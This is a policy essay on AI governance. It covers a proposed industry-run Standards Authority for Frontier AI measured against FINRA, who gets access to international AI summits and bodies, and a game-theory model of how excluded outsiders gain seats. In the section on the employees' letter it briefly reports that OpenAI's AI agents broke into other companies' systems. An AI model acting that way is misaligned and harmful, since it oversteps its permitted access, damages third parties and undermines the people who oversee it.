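The idea for a stronger body came from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. In July 2026 he called for a US organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before their release. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), he suggested either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, in which an industry writes and enforces rules for its own members. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms.

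For a while, the government seemed interested in an independent AI regulator with industry input. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering one. Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on one.

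On 15 September OpenAI said publicly that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). Nearly everything else about the plan comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks began before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) adds that the three companies intend to go ahead without government oversight.

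The proposed body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) is a detailed Chinese-language summary of the later report. The authority would support third-party testing before release, write rules for how developers report incidents, spell out what the companies' existing voluntary promises require in practice, and certify independent auditors. The planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. Some of them doubt that CAISI has the resources to keep up with frontier models, and want to add to its tests.

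The same unnamed sources explain why the federal version stalled. The White House had drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 attributes the stall to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both accounts could be true, since Huang also advises the president. The White House then reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government went further.

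The reported candidates for the senior posts include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. ETV Bharat reports that the companies have approached both about leading the authority. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg are also on the list. The reported candidates for scientific adviser are Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, and Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. According to 李, the companies had not contacted everyone on the list, and some may no longer be under consideration.

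Christiano is another expert involved in several of these institutions, and he could now advise a body that sets standards for both Anthropic and OpenAI. An authority that relies on such a small group will hear a narrow range of views, and some of its experts will be judging institutions they helped to run.

Meta has refused to join industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Zuckerberg rejects such coordination and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products. But Meta did join the Frontier Model Forum and sign the White House Accord, under which each company hires its own auditor, so he seems to object specifically to a shared body with authority over Meta.

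The authority would probably exclude Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, from its first round of evaluations. It could include them later if their models became capable enough, as measured by benchmarks the authority would write. As of late September 2026, the date of the latest reliable reports, the founders hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had not settled its membership rules, and Stan notes that its enforcement powers had not been set out.

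### How the plan differs from FINRA

FINRA is a private organisation, but federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to belong to it. If FINRA expels a firm, the firm can generally no longer do that business. FINRA can also fine or suspend firms and individuals, or bar a person from the industry for life.

FINRA's board includes people from outside the industry. The law requires only that at least one director represent investors and the companies that issue securities, and have no connection with a member firm. FINRA's bylaws go further and require public governors to outnumber industry governors. Member firms elect some of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, mid-sized and large firms, so the largest firms can't take all the elected seats. The board itself fills the public seats, so investors have representatives on the board but don't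 vote for them.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. It publishes FINRA's proposed rules for comment and must approve most of them before they take effect. It can also rewrite the rules and overturn penalties, and firms that lose an appeal to the SEC can go to a federal court. In its present form, the AI authority would be a private rule-writer like FINRA but would lack nearly all the checks that make FINRA answerable to others.

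| | FINRA | Frontier Model Forum | Standards Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who belongs | Nearly every firm that trades securities with the public, by law | Frontier developers that qualify and choose to join | Undecided; Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it |
| Public seats | More public governors than industry governors | No members from outside industry | None announced |
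| Government supervisor | SEC | None | None planned |
| Power to punish | Fines, suspensions, expulsion and lifetime bars | No power to fine | Not set out |

The missing supervisor also matters legally. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) presents a paper by law professor Kevin Frazier on whether Congress could create such a body. American courts have let private organisations help regulate an industry when a government agency supervises them. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC could review the decision. A purely voluntary authority avoids this problem because it uses no government power, but for the same reason it can't compel anyone to join or obey.

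The authority might still have some indirect force. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes in discussing the White House Accord that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish companies that break public promises. The FTC could likewise punish a developer that falsely claimed to meet the authority's standards, but not one that never made the claim.

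### Arguments for and against self-regulation

Supporters of self-regulation argue that the industry can write better rules and write them sooner. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives an example of how official rules go out of date. Some legal definitions of a frontier model depended on features such as the computing power used in training. Developers then found that extra training could turn existing models into much stronger "reasoning" models, and several of the definitions did not cover these new models.

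The second argument for industry involvement is expertise. Frazier thinks existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting the risks of highly capable models or judging developers' safeguards. Developers employ people with the relevant expertise, and Hassabis argued that industry money would be necessary to attract such people and pay for computing power.

An industry body may also get better access, because companies are more willing to show unreleased models and embarrassing test results to an organisation they trust with secrets. Ball adds that rivals who share safety information directly risk breaking antitrust law, so they need a go-between. The go-between could be a private body, but he says a government one would also do.

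These are good reasons to involve the industry, but not to leave out a supervisor. The planned authority has no supervisor and no competitors. FINRA also draws on its members' knowledge and money, but the SEC oversees it. Under Ball's own plan, the government would authorise and oversee several competing private bodies, and developers who opted in would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball wants public oversight partly because competition could tempt these bodies to attract developers with lax standards.

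Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, also draws on finance and accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory organisations, but not as a replacement for public oversight. FINRA's record gives this caution some support. Its own 2009 review found that examiners had missed repeated warnings about the financier Allen Stanford, who ran a multibillion-dollar fraud. FINRA missed this despite having compulsory membership, lifetime bans and a federal supervisor, so a voluntary body will probably miss things too. US senator Bernie Sanders goes further than Steele and wants binding international rules in place of voluntary standards.

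Rival companies worry more about being shut out. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but asks who writes them and who takes part. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has similarly warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that act as a "moat" against competitors.

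Gomez has a commercial interest in making this charge, and it is premature because a voluntary standard that initially leaves out Meta and many open models doesn't directly burden them. The standard could harm them later if governments, insurers or large customers started to require the authority's certificate. The authority's founders would then have set the terms on which competitors could sell, and a small developer might struggle to pay for tests designed around the budgets of Google and OpenAI.

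Seats for rivals and the public would reduce this risk, and the founders could grant them most easily now, before any member has votes to lose. The National Association of Securities Dealers, the brokers' association that preceded FINRA, was 57 years old when the SEC, which supervised it and had the power to insist on changes, brought a case against it. In 1996 the SEC found that the association had failed to act against dealers who coordinated their prices at investors' expense. The association settled and agreed to give at least half the seats on its board to people from outside the industry.

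## Which countries and groups enter international AI bodies

Unlike the brokers' association, an international summit or a network of government institutes has no supervisor that could make it admit outsiders. The convener largely decides whom to admit, and a country or group left out has nowhere to appeal. The United Nations comes closest to an exception, because its General Assembly gives each of the 193 member states a vote and has published the rules for its AI bodies.

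### AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The UK government hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and chose the guests. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reports that the organiser, Matt Clifford, planned for about 100 attendees, partly because the venue is small. The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) has 27 governments besides the host, 46 academic and civil-society bodies, 40 companies and other industry bodies, and seven multilateral organisations.

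The attendee list for the AI Safety Summit included China and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African governments, and Brazil was the only Latin American one. Half of the industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The academic and civil-society group consisted mostly of universities, think tanks and research institutes. It included some prominent critics of AI companies, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, but no trade union or consumer organisation.

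Most guests had little chance to change the summit's main text, the Bletchley Declaration, because British officials had negotiated it with other governments beforehand and published it on the opening day. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, discussed testing models before release.

Later hosts also negotiated the declarations with other governments, but the list of signatories changed a good deal from one summit to the next.

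| Summit | Who signed the declaration | Who stayed out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 governments, including the United States and China | No leading AI power |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' text; 27 countries and the EU signed a ministers' text | China signed neither |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China | The United States and the United Kingdom |
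| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 90 countries, including the United States and China | No leading AI power |

The figure for Bletchley Park comes from the UK government's statement to Parliament. At the Seoul summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, signed their own set of safety commitments. Civil-society groups had no comparable document to sign.

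Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris summit's text for different reasons. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and dealt too little with national security. In his speech at the summit, Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation. A government's refusal embarrasses the host, so threatening to refuse gives a government leverage over the text that a charity, whose signature nobody needs, does not have.

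*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes how summit hosts have let outsiders participate more since Bletchley Park. The Paris summit had a steering committee with members from outside government and working groups with varying influence, but it restricted access to the main event. India set up working groups and expert groups before its summit, put civil-society sessions on the official programme and let the general public attend. But the organisers kept civil society out on the day of the prime minister's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were present.

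Hickok and colleagues conclude that civil society gets more and more invitations to speak but has almost no part in setting the agenda or taking decisions. They work for two organisations that ran a side event for more than 400 people in New Delhi, so they know the process well and have an interest in a larger role. Their most useful criticism is that the summits have no permanent secretariat, no published process for choosing the next host and no system for checking whether anyone kept the last summit's promises. A group that wins a place on one host's steering committee has to start again with the next host, which for 2027 is Switzerland.

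### The International Network of AI Safety Institutes

The leaders' group at Seoul also agreed to link their safety institutes, according to Digiworld's *Global leaders agree to launch international network of AI Safety Institutes*. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

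The members differ slightly from the group that joined the leaders' agreement at Seoul, and signing that agreement was neither necessary nor sufficient for membership. Germany and Italy had joined it, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, but did not become members in their own right, although the European Commission is a member. Kenya became a founder after signing only the ministers' text at Seoul.

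In its mission statement, the Network promises to engage countries "in all regions of the world and at all levels of development", but the statement sets no membership criteria and describes no application procedure, so it is unclear how a country could join. The Network still had the same ten members in July 2026, when the UK's AISI listed them in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China is not a member, nor is India, which announced its own safety institute in January 2025. Either country would presumably have to persuade the existing members to admit it, and would have no rule to cite if they refused.

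One proposal would make the terms clearer. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from an American think tank, suggests three tiers:

- Core members would have an established institute and full decision-making powers.
- Associate members, with newer programmes, would contribute through working groups and get some shared resources.
- Observers could include other countries, companies, universities and international organisations.

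This would at least make clear what a country must do to get a vote. It would also favour countries that can afford to build an institute, and those countries would choose methods that everyone else may end up using.

Only government bodies belong to the Network, but some companies and civil-society groups attended its July 2026 meeting, held in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference. The members had just finished the Network's first guidance document, which gives advice on how to plan, run and compare tests. It is written mainly for third-party evaluators, who are not members.

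In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change of name to the group's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) emphasized the removal of "safety" in its headline.

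The United Kingdom and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes. The American government later did the same with its testing consortium, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. American pressure is a plausible guess, but the official explanation doesn't mention it. Governments can also cooperate on measurement while disagreeing about how dangerous AI is. The daily work probably changed little, since testing was one of the Network's four original priorities and members had already run joint exercises. But inclusion was another of the four, and a country hoping to join has fewer grounds to argue for admission to a group that defines itself by technical measurement.

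### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general holds an open call, considers nominations, including those from governments, and recommends 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipina journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

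More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 places, according to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), an essay on experts who hold several public roles. The 19 women and 21 men selected come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that the panel looks less balanced by residence. More than half of the members are based in Europe and North America, including nine in the United States and four in the United Kingdom. The nationality limit does not prevent this. For example, UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel* lists Hoda Heidari under Iran and Aleksandra Korolova under Latvia, but both work at American universities. Such members may know their home countries well, but appointing them doesn't add researchers who work without American funding and computing power.

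The UN panel's rules on company ties are looser than the EU's. Members of the EU's scientific panel must be independent of every AI provider, while the UN bars its own employees but not those of AI companies. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* identifies two members, Joëlle Barral and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, as a research director at Google DeepMind and a scientist at a Microsoft lab, respectively. Candidates had to disclose all conflicts of interest. Kahl adds that the UN assessed these disclosures before nominating anyone and agreed safeguards where necessary, such as stepping aside from a particular decision.

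The UN General Assembly created its AI panel in August 2025 without a vote. When the appointments came up in February 2026, the United States demanded a vote and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records the result as 117 in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said manages a leading state-owned bank. The vote covered the whole list of 40 nominees, so Ukraine could not reject just one. The Assembly formally appoints the members, but the secretary-general made most of the choices when he drew up the list.

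The United States lost the vote, which shows that a single powerful government can't veto a UN appointment of this kind the way it could in the Security Council. The panel still includes two Americans.

The panel covers only non-military AI, and its annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs declined to recommend policies in the first report because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The panel's report found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It also argued that countries lag behind partly because they lack access to AI and partly because they can't influence how it develops. A seat on the panel lets an expert from such a country document this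 problem, but gives the country no influence over developers.

### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The same resolution set up an annual Global Dialogue, where governments and others discuss the panel's report and AI policy. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations counted more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 "stakeholder entities", such as companies, charities and universities.

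A group from outside government could send a written submission during the eight months of preparation, and the organisers received 1,532 of these from organisations and individuals. It could also attend if it passed accreditation and registration. CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* notes that nobody could attend purely as an individual. A few representatives could hope for a larger role, since the organisers planned to have one government and one stakeholder representative chair each thematic session together, according to CADE's *UN begins organising thematic leadership for AI governance summit*. With so many groups and only two days, most of those present can't have had much time to speak.

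In their written submissions, governments gave top priority to capacity-building, which means helping countries develop their own AI skills and infrastructure. Tanner and colleagues report that most other groups put safety first. The two overall co-chairs had to decide how to reflect this disagreement, because they choose the main topics and write the summary. The president of the General Assembly appoints the co-chairs, who in 2026 were ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia.

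Governments will have more control over the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must hold consultations between governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. They must consider stakeholders' contributions, but stakeholders won't be parties to the agreement. The UN General Assembly can then decide whether to continue the Dialogue, as part of a wider review of its digital policies.

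### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley Park also commissioned a scientific review, now called the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), but their powers differed a great deal:

- Bengio, as chair, had ultimate responsibility for the report. He also had authority over its scope and the choice of writers and senior advisers, according to Kahl.
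- A team of more than 30 writers, led by Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl under Bengio, had full discretion over the content.
- An Expert Advisory Panel gave "technical feedback only". Governments and international organisations nominated its members. The report names 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN as nominators, and the United States is not among them.
- Twenty-four senior advisers, including Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu, commented on a full draft.
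- Thirty civil-society organisations and 18 companies also reviewed the draft. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The writers had to consider the reviewers' feedback but could decide what to use. On Arnstein's ladder, the nominated panel and the outside reviewers were consulted, and only the writing team held any power. One advantage is that no government or company could delete a finding it disliked. The choice of topics is much less open to outsiders. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, and the 2026 edition dropped these to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues say that they consulted extensively first and that the UN panel can cover the broader concerns. A group that works on copyright could still comment on the new draft, but the draft no longer covered its subject.

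Kahl describes how Bengio's position has also raised questions in the UK Parliament. In April 2025 the government announced a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the Quebec research institute Bengio founded, to employ researchers and writers for the report. A member of the House of Lords asked the government to publish its assessment of possible conflicts of interest, or a summary of it. A minister replied that the law required the government only to confirm that an assessment existed.

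A second question, in October 2026, concerned the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. Bengio sits on the fund's advisory board and leads one of the 60 projects it supports, at LawZero, a non-profit he founded. The government answered that LawZero's grant was worth up to £697,756 over 21 months and that the advisory board has no role in choosing individual grants. The question also asked which interests board members had declared and whether any had stepped aside, but the government did not answer that part. Kahl, who doesn't accuse Bengio of wrongdoing, is concerned that each institution checks its own decision but nobody checks how the roles affect one another, for instance whether an adviser helped set priorities that later favoured his own project.

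Overlapping leadership is a further problem, which proper declarations wouldn't solve. Experts at a July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought that international bodies were converging on a common list of AI risks, partly because of the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report. Bengio chaired the first and co-chairs the second. The two groups have mostly different members, and both may well be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had led them.

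### Do small meetings reach agreement sooner?

The British government defended its short guest list at Bletchley Park on practical grounds. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said the summit would bring together a small number of participants who had already thought about frontier AI. NEN's *The US, France, Singapore, Italy, Japan and China among nations confirmed* reported a further argument, that talks were urgent because companies would launch new models the following year with capabilities that perhaps nobody would fully understand.

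There is some evidence for this defence. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report in November 2023 and received the first full edition 14 months later. UN members agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel, and its first report took 22 months. The Network held its first meeting only six months after its statement of intent. Two governments can move faster still. The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026 without needing anyone else's consent.

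But the number of countries involved doesn't determine whether they agree. More than three times as many countries signed the New Delhi declaration as signed Bletchley Park's, including both of the governments that had refused to sign in Paris. The New Delhi declaration was easy to sign because it was voluntary and had no mechanism for tracking promises. What governments want from AI seems to matter more than how many of them take part.

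Keeping international AI meetings and bodies small has also rarely meant excluding companies. In June 2026 France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others to a working lunch with the leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies. About two weeks later the UN's telecommunications agency launched the AI for Good Global Commission, whose roughly 44 members include heads of state, UN officials and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. A host can reasonably say that it needs to talk to the people who build the models, but it is harder to argue that there is room for them and not for a trade union.

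Countries also have more options than charities if an international body excludes them. China isn't in the Network, but it has sponsored its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said the new organisation had no Western members and few African ones, and thought it offered few clear commitments so far. They also worried that rival American and Chinese initiatives would split the international debate in two.

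The argument for small meetings is therefore strongest when countries negotiate the final text and much weaker when they choose its subject. Hickok and colleagues want governments, companies and civil society to deliberate together throughout, which might well slow a summit down. A smaller change would be for the host to publish its draft agenda and declaration a few months ahead, invite comments and explain which ones it rejected. The Swiss government could do this before the 2027 summit without inviting anyone else to the negotiations.

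## When pressure from outsiders wins them a voice

A summit host or an industry group can admit more people whenever it likes, but it has little reason to do so if excluding them does it no harm. The best-known theory of why powerful people share power is that they do so in response to a threat. It was developed to explain why the vote was extended to people who lacked it.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, asked why the rich elites of nineteenth-century Europe let poorer people vote, when the poor would probably vote to tax them. Britain widened its electorate in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites feared revolution and could not prevent it with promises, because nobody believes a promise if the person making it will later have both the power and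 a reason to break it (a commitment problem). Rioters who won some relief from the government could expect to lose it once the rioting stopped, unless they also won the vote and could use it to defend that relief.

### How the model works

The model has a rich elite, which starts with all the political power, and a poor majority. Each period goes as follows:

1. Both sides learn whether the poor are in a position to revolt. The probability of this is *q* in every period, whatever happened in the last one.
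2. The elite either give everyone the vote, permanently, or keep power and choose a tax, which the state pays out in equal shares.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. If they have the vote and don't revolt, they set the tax.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a revolt always succeeds. In a dangerous period, it destroys part of the country's wealth, gives the rest to the poor and leaves the elite with nothing. In a quiet period, it would destroy everything, so the poor don't revolt and the elite pay them nothing. The elite can't make up for this with one large payment in a dangerous period, because above a certain tax rate people would move their capital into untaxed production at home. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that even the largest possible payment in a single period wouldn't stop a revolt, but that democracy would.

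The elite would rather pay the poor than share power, because if they keep power they pay only in dangerous periods, whereas a poor majority would tax them at the highest workable rate all the time. The poor accept payment if dangerous periods come often (a high *q*), since they can then expect to be paid often. If dangerous periods are rare, the poor know that the payments will soon stop, and only the vote will prevent a revolt.

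### A worked example

A simplified example shows where the dividing line comes from. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from Acemoglu and Robinson.

Suppose some outsiders are able to disrupt an institution today, and that doing so is worth 5 to them. The insiders can offer a concession worth 1 in each period they pay it. The discount factor is 0.9, so the outsiders value a concession at 0.9 if it comes one period from now, 0.81 if it comes in two periods, and so on. The insiders pay now, but later they will pay only when the threat returns, which happens with probability *q*. Their promise is therefore worth

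1 + *q* × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 1 + 9*q*

| Chance that the threat returns in a given period | Value of the promised concessions | Enough to prevent disruption worth 5? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | No |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | No |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | Yes |
| 1 (the threat is constant) | 10 | Yes |

When the chance is 0.1, the outsiders do better by disrupting the institution than by accepting a promise worth 1.9. The insiders can prevent this by giving them a permanent seat, which secures the concession in every period and is worth 10. When the chance is 0.5, the promise is enough to prevent disruption, and the insiders can keep all the seats. The dividing line is a chance of 4/9, or about 0.44.

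So a constant threat may win outsiders payments but no seat. If the threat never goes away, the insiders can pay 0.5 in each period instead of 1. These payments are worth 5 in total, just enough to make disruption pointless. Outsiders who can only occasionally cause trouble get a seat worth twice as much, provided they use their opportunity when it comes.

The seat must also give outsiders real influence. Acemoglu and Robinson note that giving the vote to only some of the poor has no value as a commitment if the rich still outnumber them at the polls. In the example with a 0.1 chance, a weaker seat would work only if it secured the concession in at least 38% of quiet periods. Most seats that outsiders hold in AI institutions are advisory, and probably few of them would secure concessions that often.

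The simple version has a flaw. If the outsiders expect to get the seat the next time they pose a threat, a single payment today plus that prospect is worth about 5.7 to them, so they would accept the payment and wait. But the insiders could postpone the seat again next time, and the outsiders should foresee this. Neither always granting the seat nor never granting it is a stable strategy here, so the outcome is less predictable than it appears in the table. Acemoglu and Robinson corrected the paper in 2018. According to *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on the paper, the correction was to the proposition that states the main result.

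The model's assumption that the poor act as a single player is a bigger problem when applied to AI. It relies on revolutionaries being able to deny a share of the spoils to anyone who doesn't take part. People who campaign for safer AI can't exclude others in this way, because safer AI would be a public good that benefits those who stayed at home as much as those who protested. A mass threat over AI safety is therefore harder to organise than the model implies, which favours small groups whose members already know one another, such as the staff of an AI company.

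### Did threats widen the vote?

There is fairly good historical evidence that threats helped to widen the vote. In *Conquered or Granted?*, Przeworski (2009) assembled data on voting rights around the world since the first representative institutions. He found that poorer classes gained the vote because of revolutionary threats, while women gained it because parties saw an electoral advantage in extending it to them.

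Nobody can observe a threat of revolution directly. Aidt and Jensen (2014) report in *Workers of the World, Unite!* that Przeworski used riots and strikes as his measure, and that his test mainly covers the period after the First World War, when many European men could already vote. Riots and strikes may also have the same causes as reform, such as a recession.

Aidt and Jensen studied whether revolutions abroad led governments to extend the vote. A revolution in one country can encourage revolutionaries next door and frighten the government there, even if nothing else in that country has changed. They listed 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and based their main estimates on the 16 largest. One additional event was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries and 75% higher odds of a suffrage reform.

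These are correlations, although the study controls for income, education, war and several other possible causes. Aidt and Jensen calculate that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result. The study is therefore good evidence that threats helped to widen the vote. But its version of the model leaves out payments, so it doesn't show that elites granted the vote because promises would have failed.

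Pressure from outsiders could also work by changing how existing voters voted. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) uses counts of the Swing riots, a wave of unrest in the English countryside, within 10 kilometres of each of 244 constituencies between the elections of 1830 and 1831. Most of the rioters had no vote, but voters who had seen riots nearby became more likely to elect politicians who supported reform.

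One well-known piece of evidence that governments extend the vote to avoid revolt is much weaker than it looks. Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's 1832 reform, as saying that its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution", and Aidt and Jensen repeat the quotation. Osborne (2017), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, found that it joins two statements from different occasions. He argues that by "revolution" Grey meant a complete change of the electoral system, including universal suffrage. On that reading, Grey was offering a small reform to avoid a larger one rather than to prevent an uprising.

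Historians also disagree about what the reformers wanted. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* argues that the governing Whigs were mainly trying to limit the Crown's power, and points out that redistribution and public health spending began only decades later. In Lizzeri and Persico's rival theory, part of the elite gains from a wider vote. A threat can matter in all these accounts, but it may have influenced the timing of reform more than the reasons for it.

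### Does a constant threat win less?

The prediction about constant threats has had fewer tests. Acemoglu and Robinson use the example of Germany, which in the late nineteenth century had the largest socialist party in Europe and a strong labour movement. Its rulers introduced social insurance but kept control of the government until 1919, while Britain and France, with weaker socialist parties, extended the vote. This fits the model well, since German workers could believe the elite's promises if they would always be able to enforce them.

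Przeworski disputes the example. Germany gave most men the vote when it unified, so Acemoglu and Robinson have to argue that this vote was ineffective. They have some grounds for this, since landlords controlled rural voting and parliament could not appoint ministers. But Przeworski also cites the economic historian Peter Lindert, who found that the insurance programmes redistributed very little. If workers received neither power nor much money, Germany is a poor example of a generous payment in place of a seat.

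*Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) provides a better test, from Russia. In 1864, three years after freeing the serfs, the tsar's government set up local assemblies that could raise taxes and spend money on schools and health care. The law fixed how many seats peasants received in each of 365 districts, and their share varied widely. The study compared peasants' seats with the frequency of peasant unrest between 1851 and 1863. Where unrest had been more frequent, peasants got fewer seats, which the model predicts and most rival theories don't.

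The Russian evidence supports the surprising prediction but casts doubt on the explanation behind it. If commitment was the explanation, frequent unrest should have helped peasants get schools most in the districts without assemblies, where they had no seats to rely on. Dower and colleagues instead found that the relationship between unrest and schooling was more negative in those districts. Perhaps officials distrusted peasants who rioted often and gave them fewer seats for that reason.

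### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported over 1,200 the next day, and the software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324.

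The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down if necessary, but did not demand an immediate slowdown. They didn't ask for a seat on a company's board, a staff vote on releases or a place in the body that would develop these tools.

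It is hard to say whether the letter was pressure from outsiders. Most employees have no decision rights in their companies, so for them it was more like a petition. But The Next Web reports that chief executives and chief scientists signed too. They could already slow their own companies but couldn't make competitors slow down, so they had a good reason to ask a government to coordinate a slowdown.

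OpenAI's response was friendly. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the company said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that OpenAI hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Neither statement set a date for slowing down or specified how fast would be too fast. Altman also said that the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. This was a real concession, but OpenAI controlled when the pause would begin and end.

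The letter produced only a vague promise. The developers' later pledges to host outside evaluators are more specific, but they are still promises. The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force both followed within about ten weeks, and neither has a place for the companies' staff.

Under the model, such a mild response was enough because the signatories' request included no threat of a strike or mass resignation, so the companies had no disruption to avert by conceding more. OpenAI's employees did make such a threat in 2023 and got Altman reinstated, but they used their leverage to decide who ran the company and gained no vote of their own.

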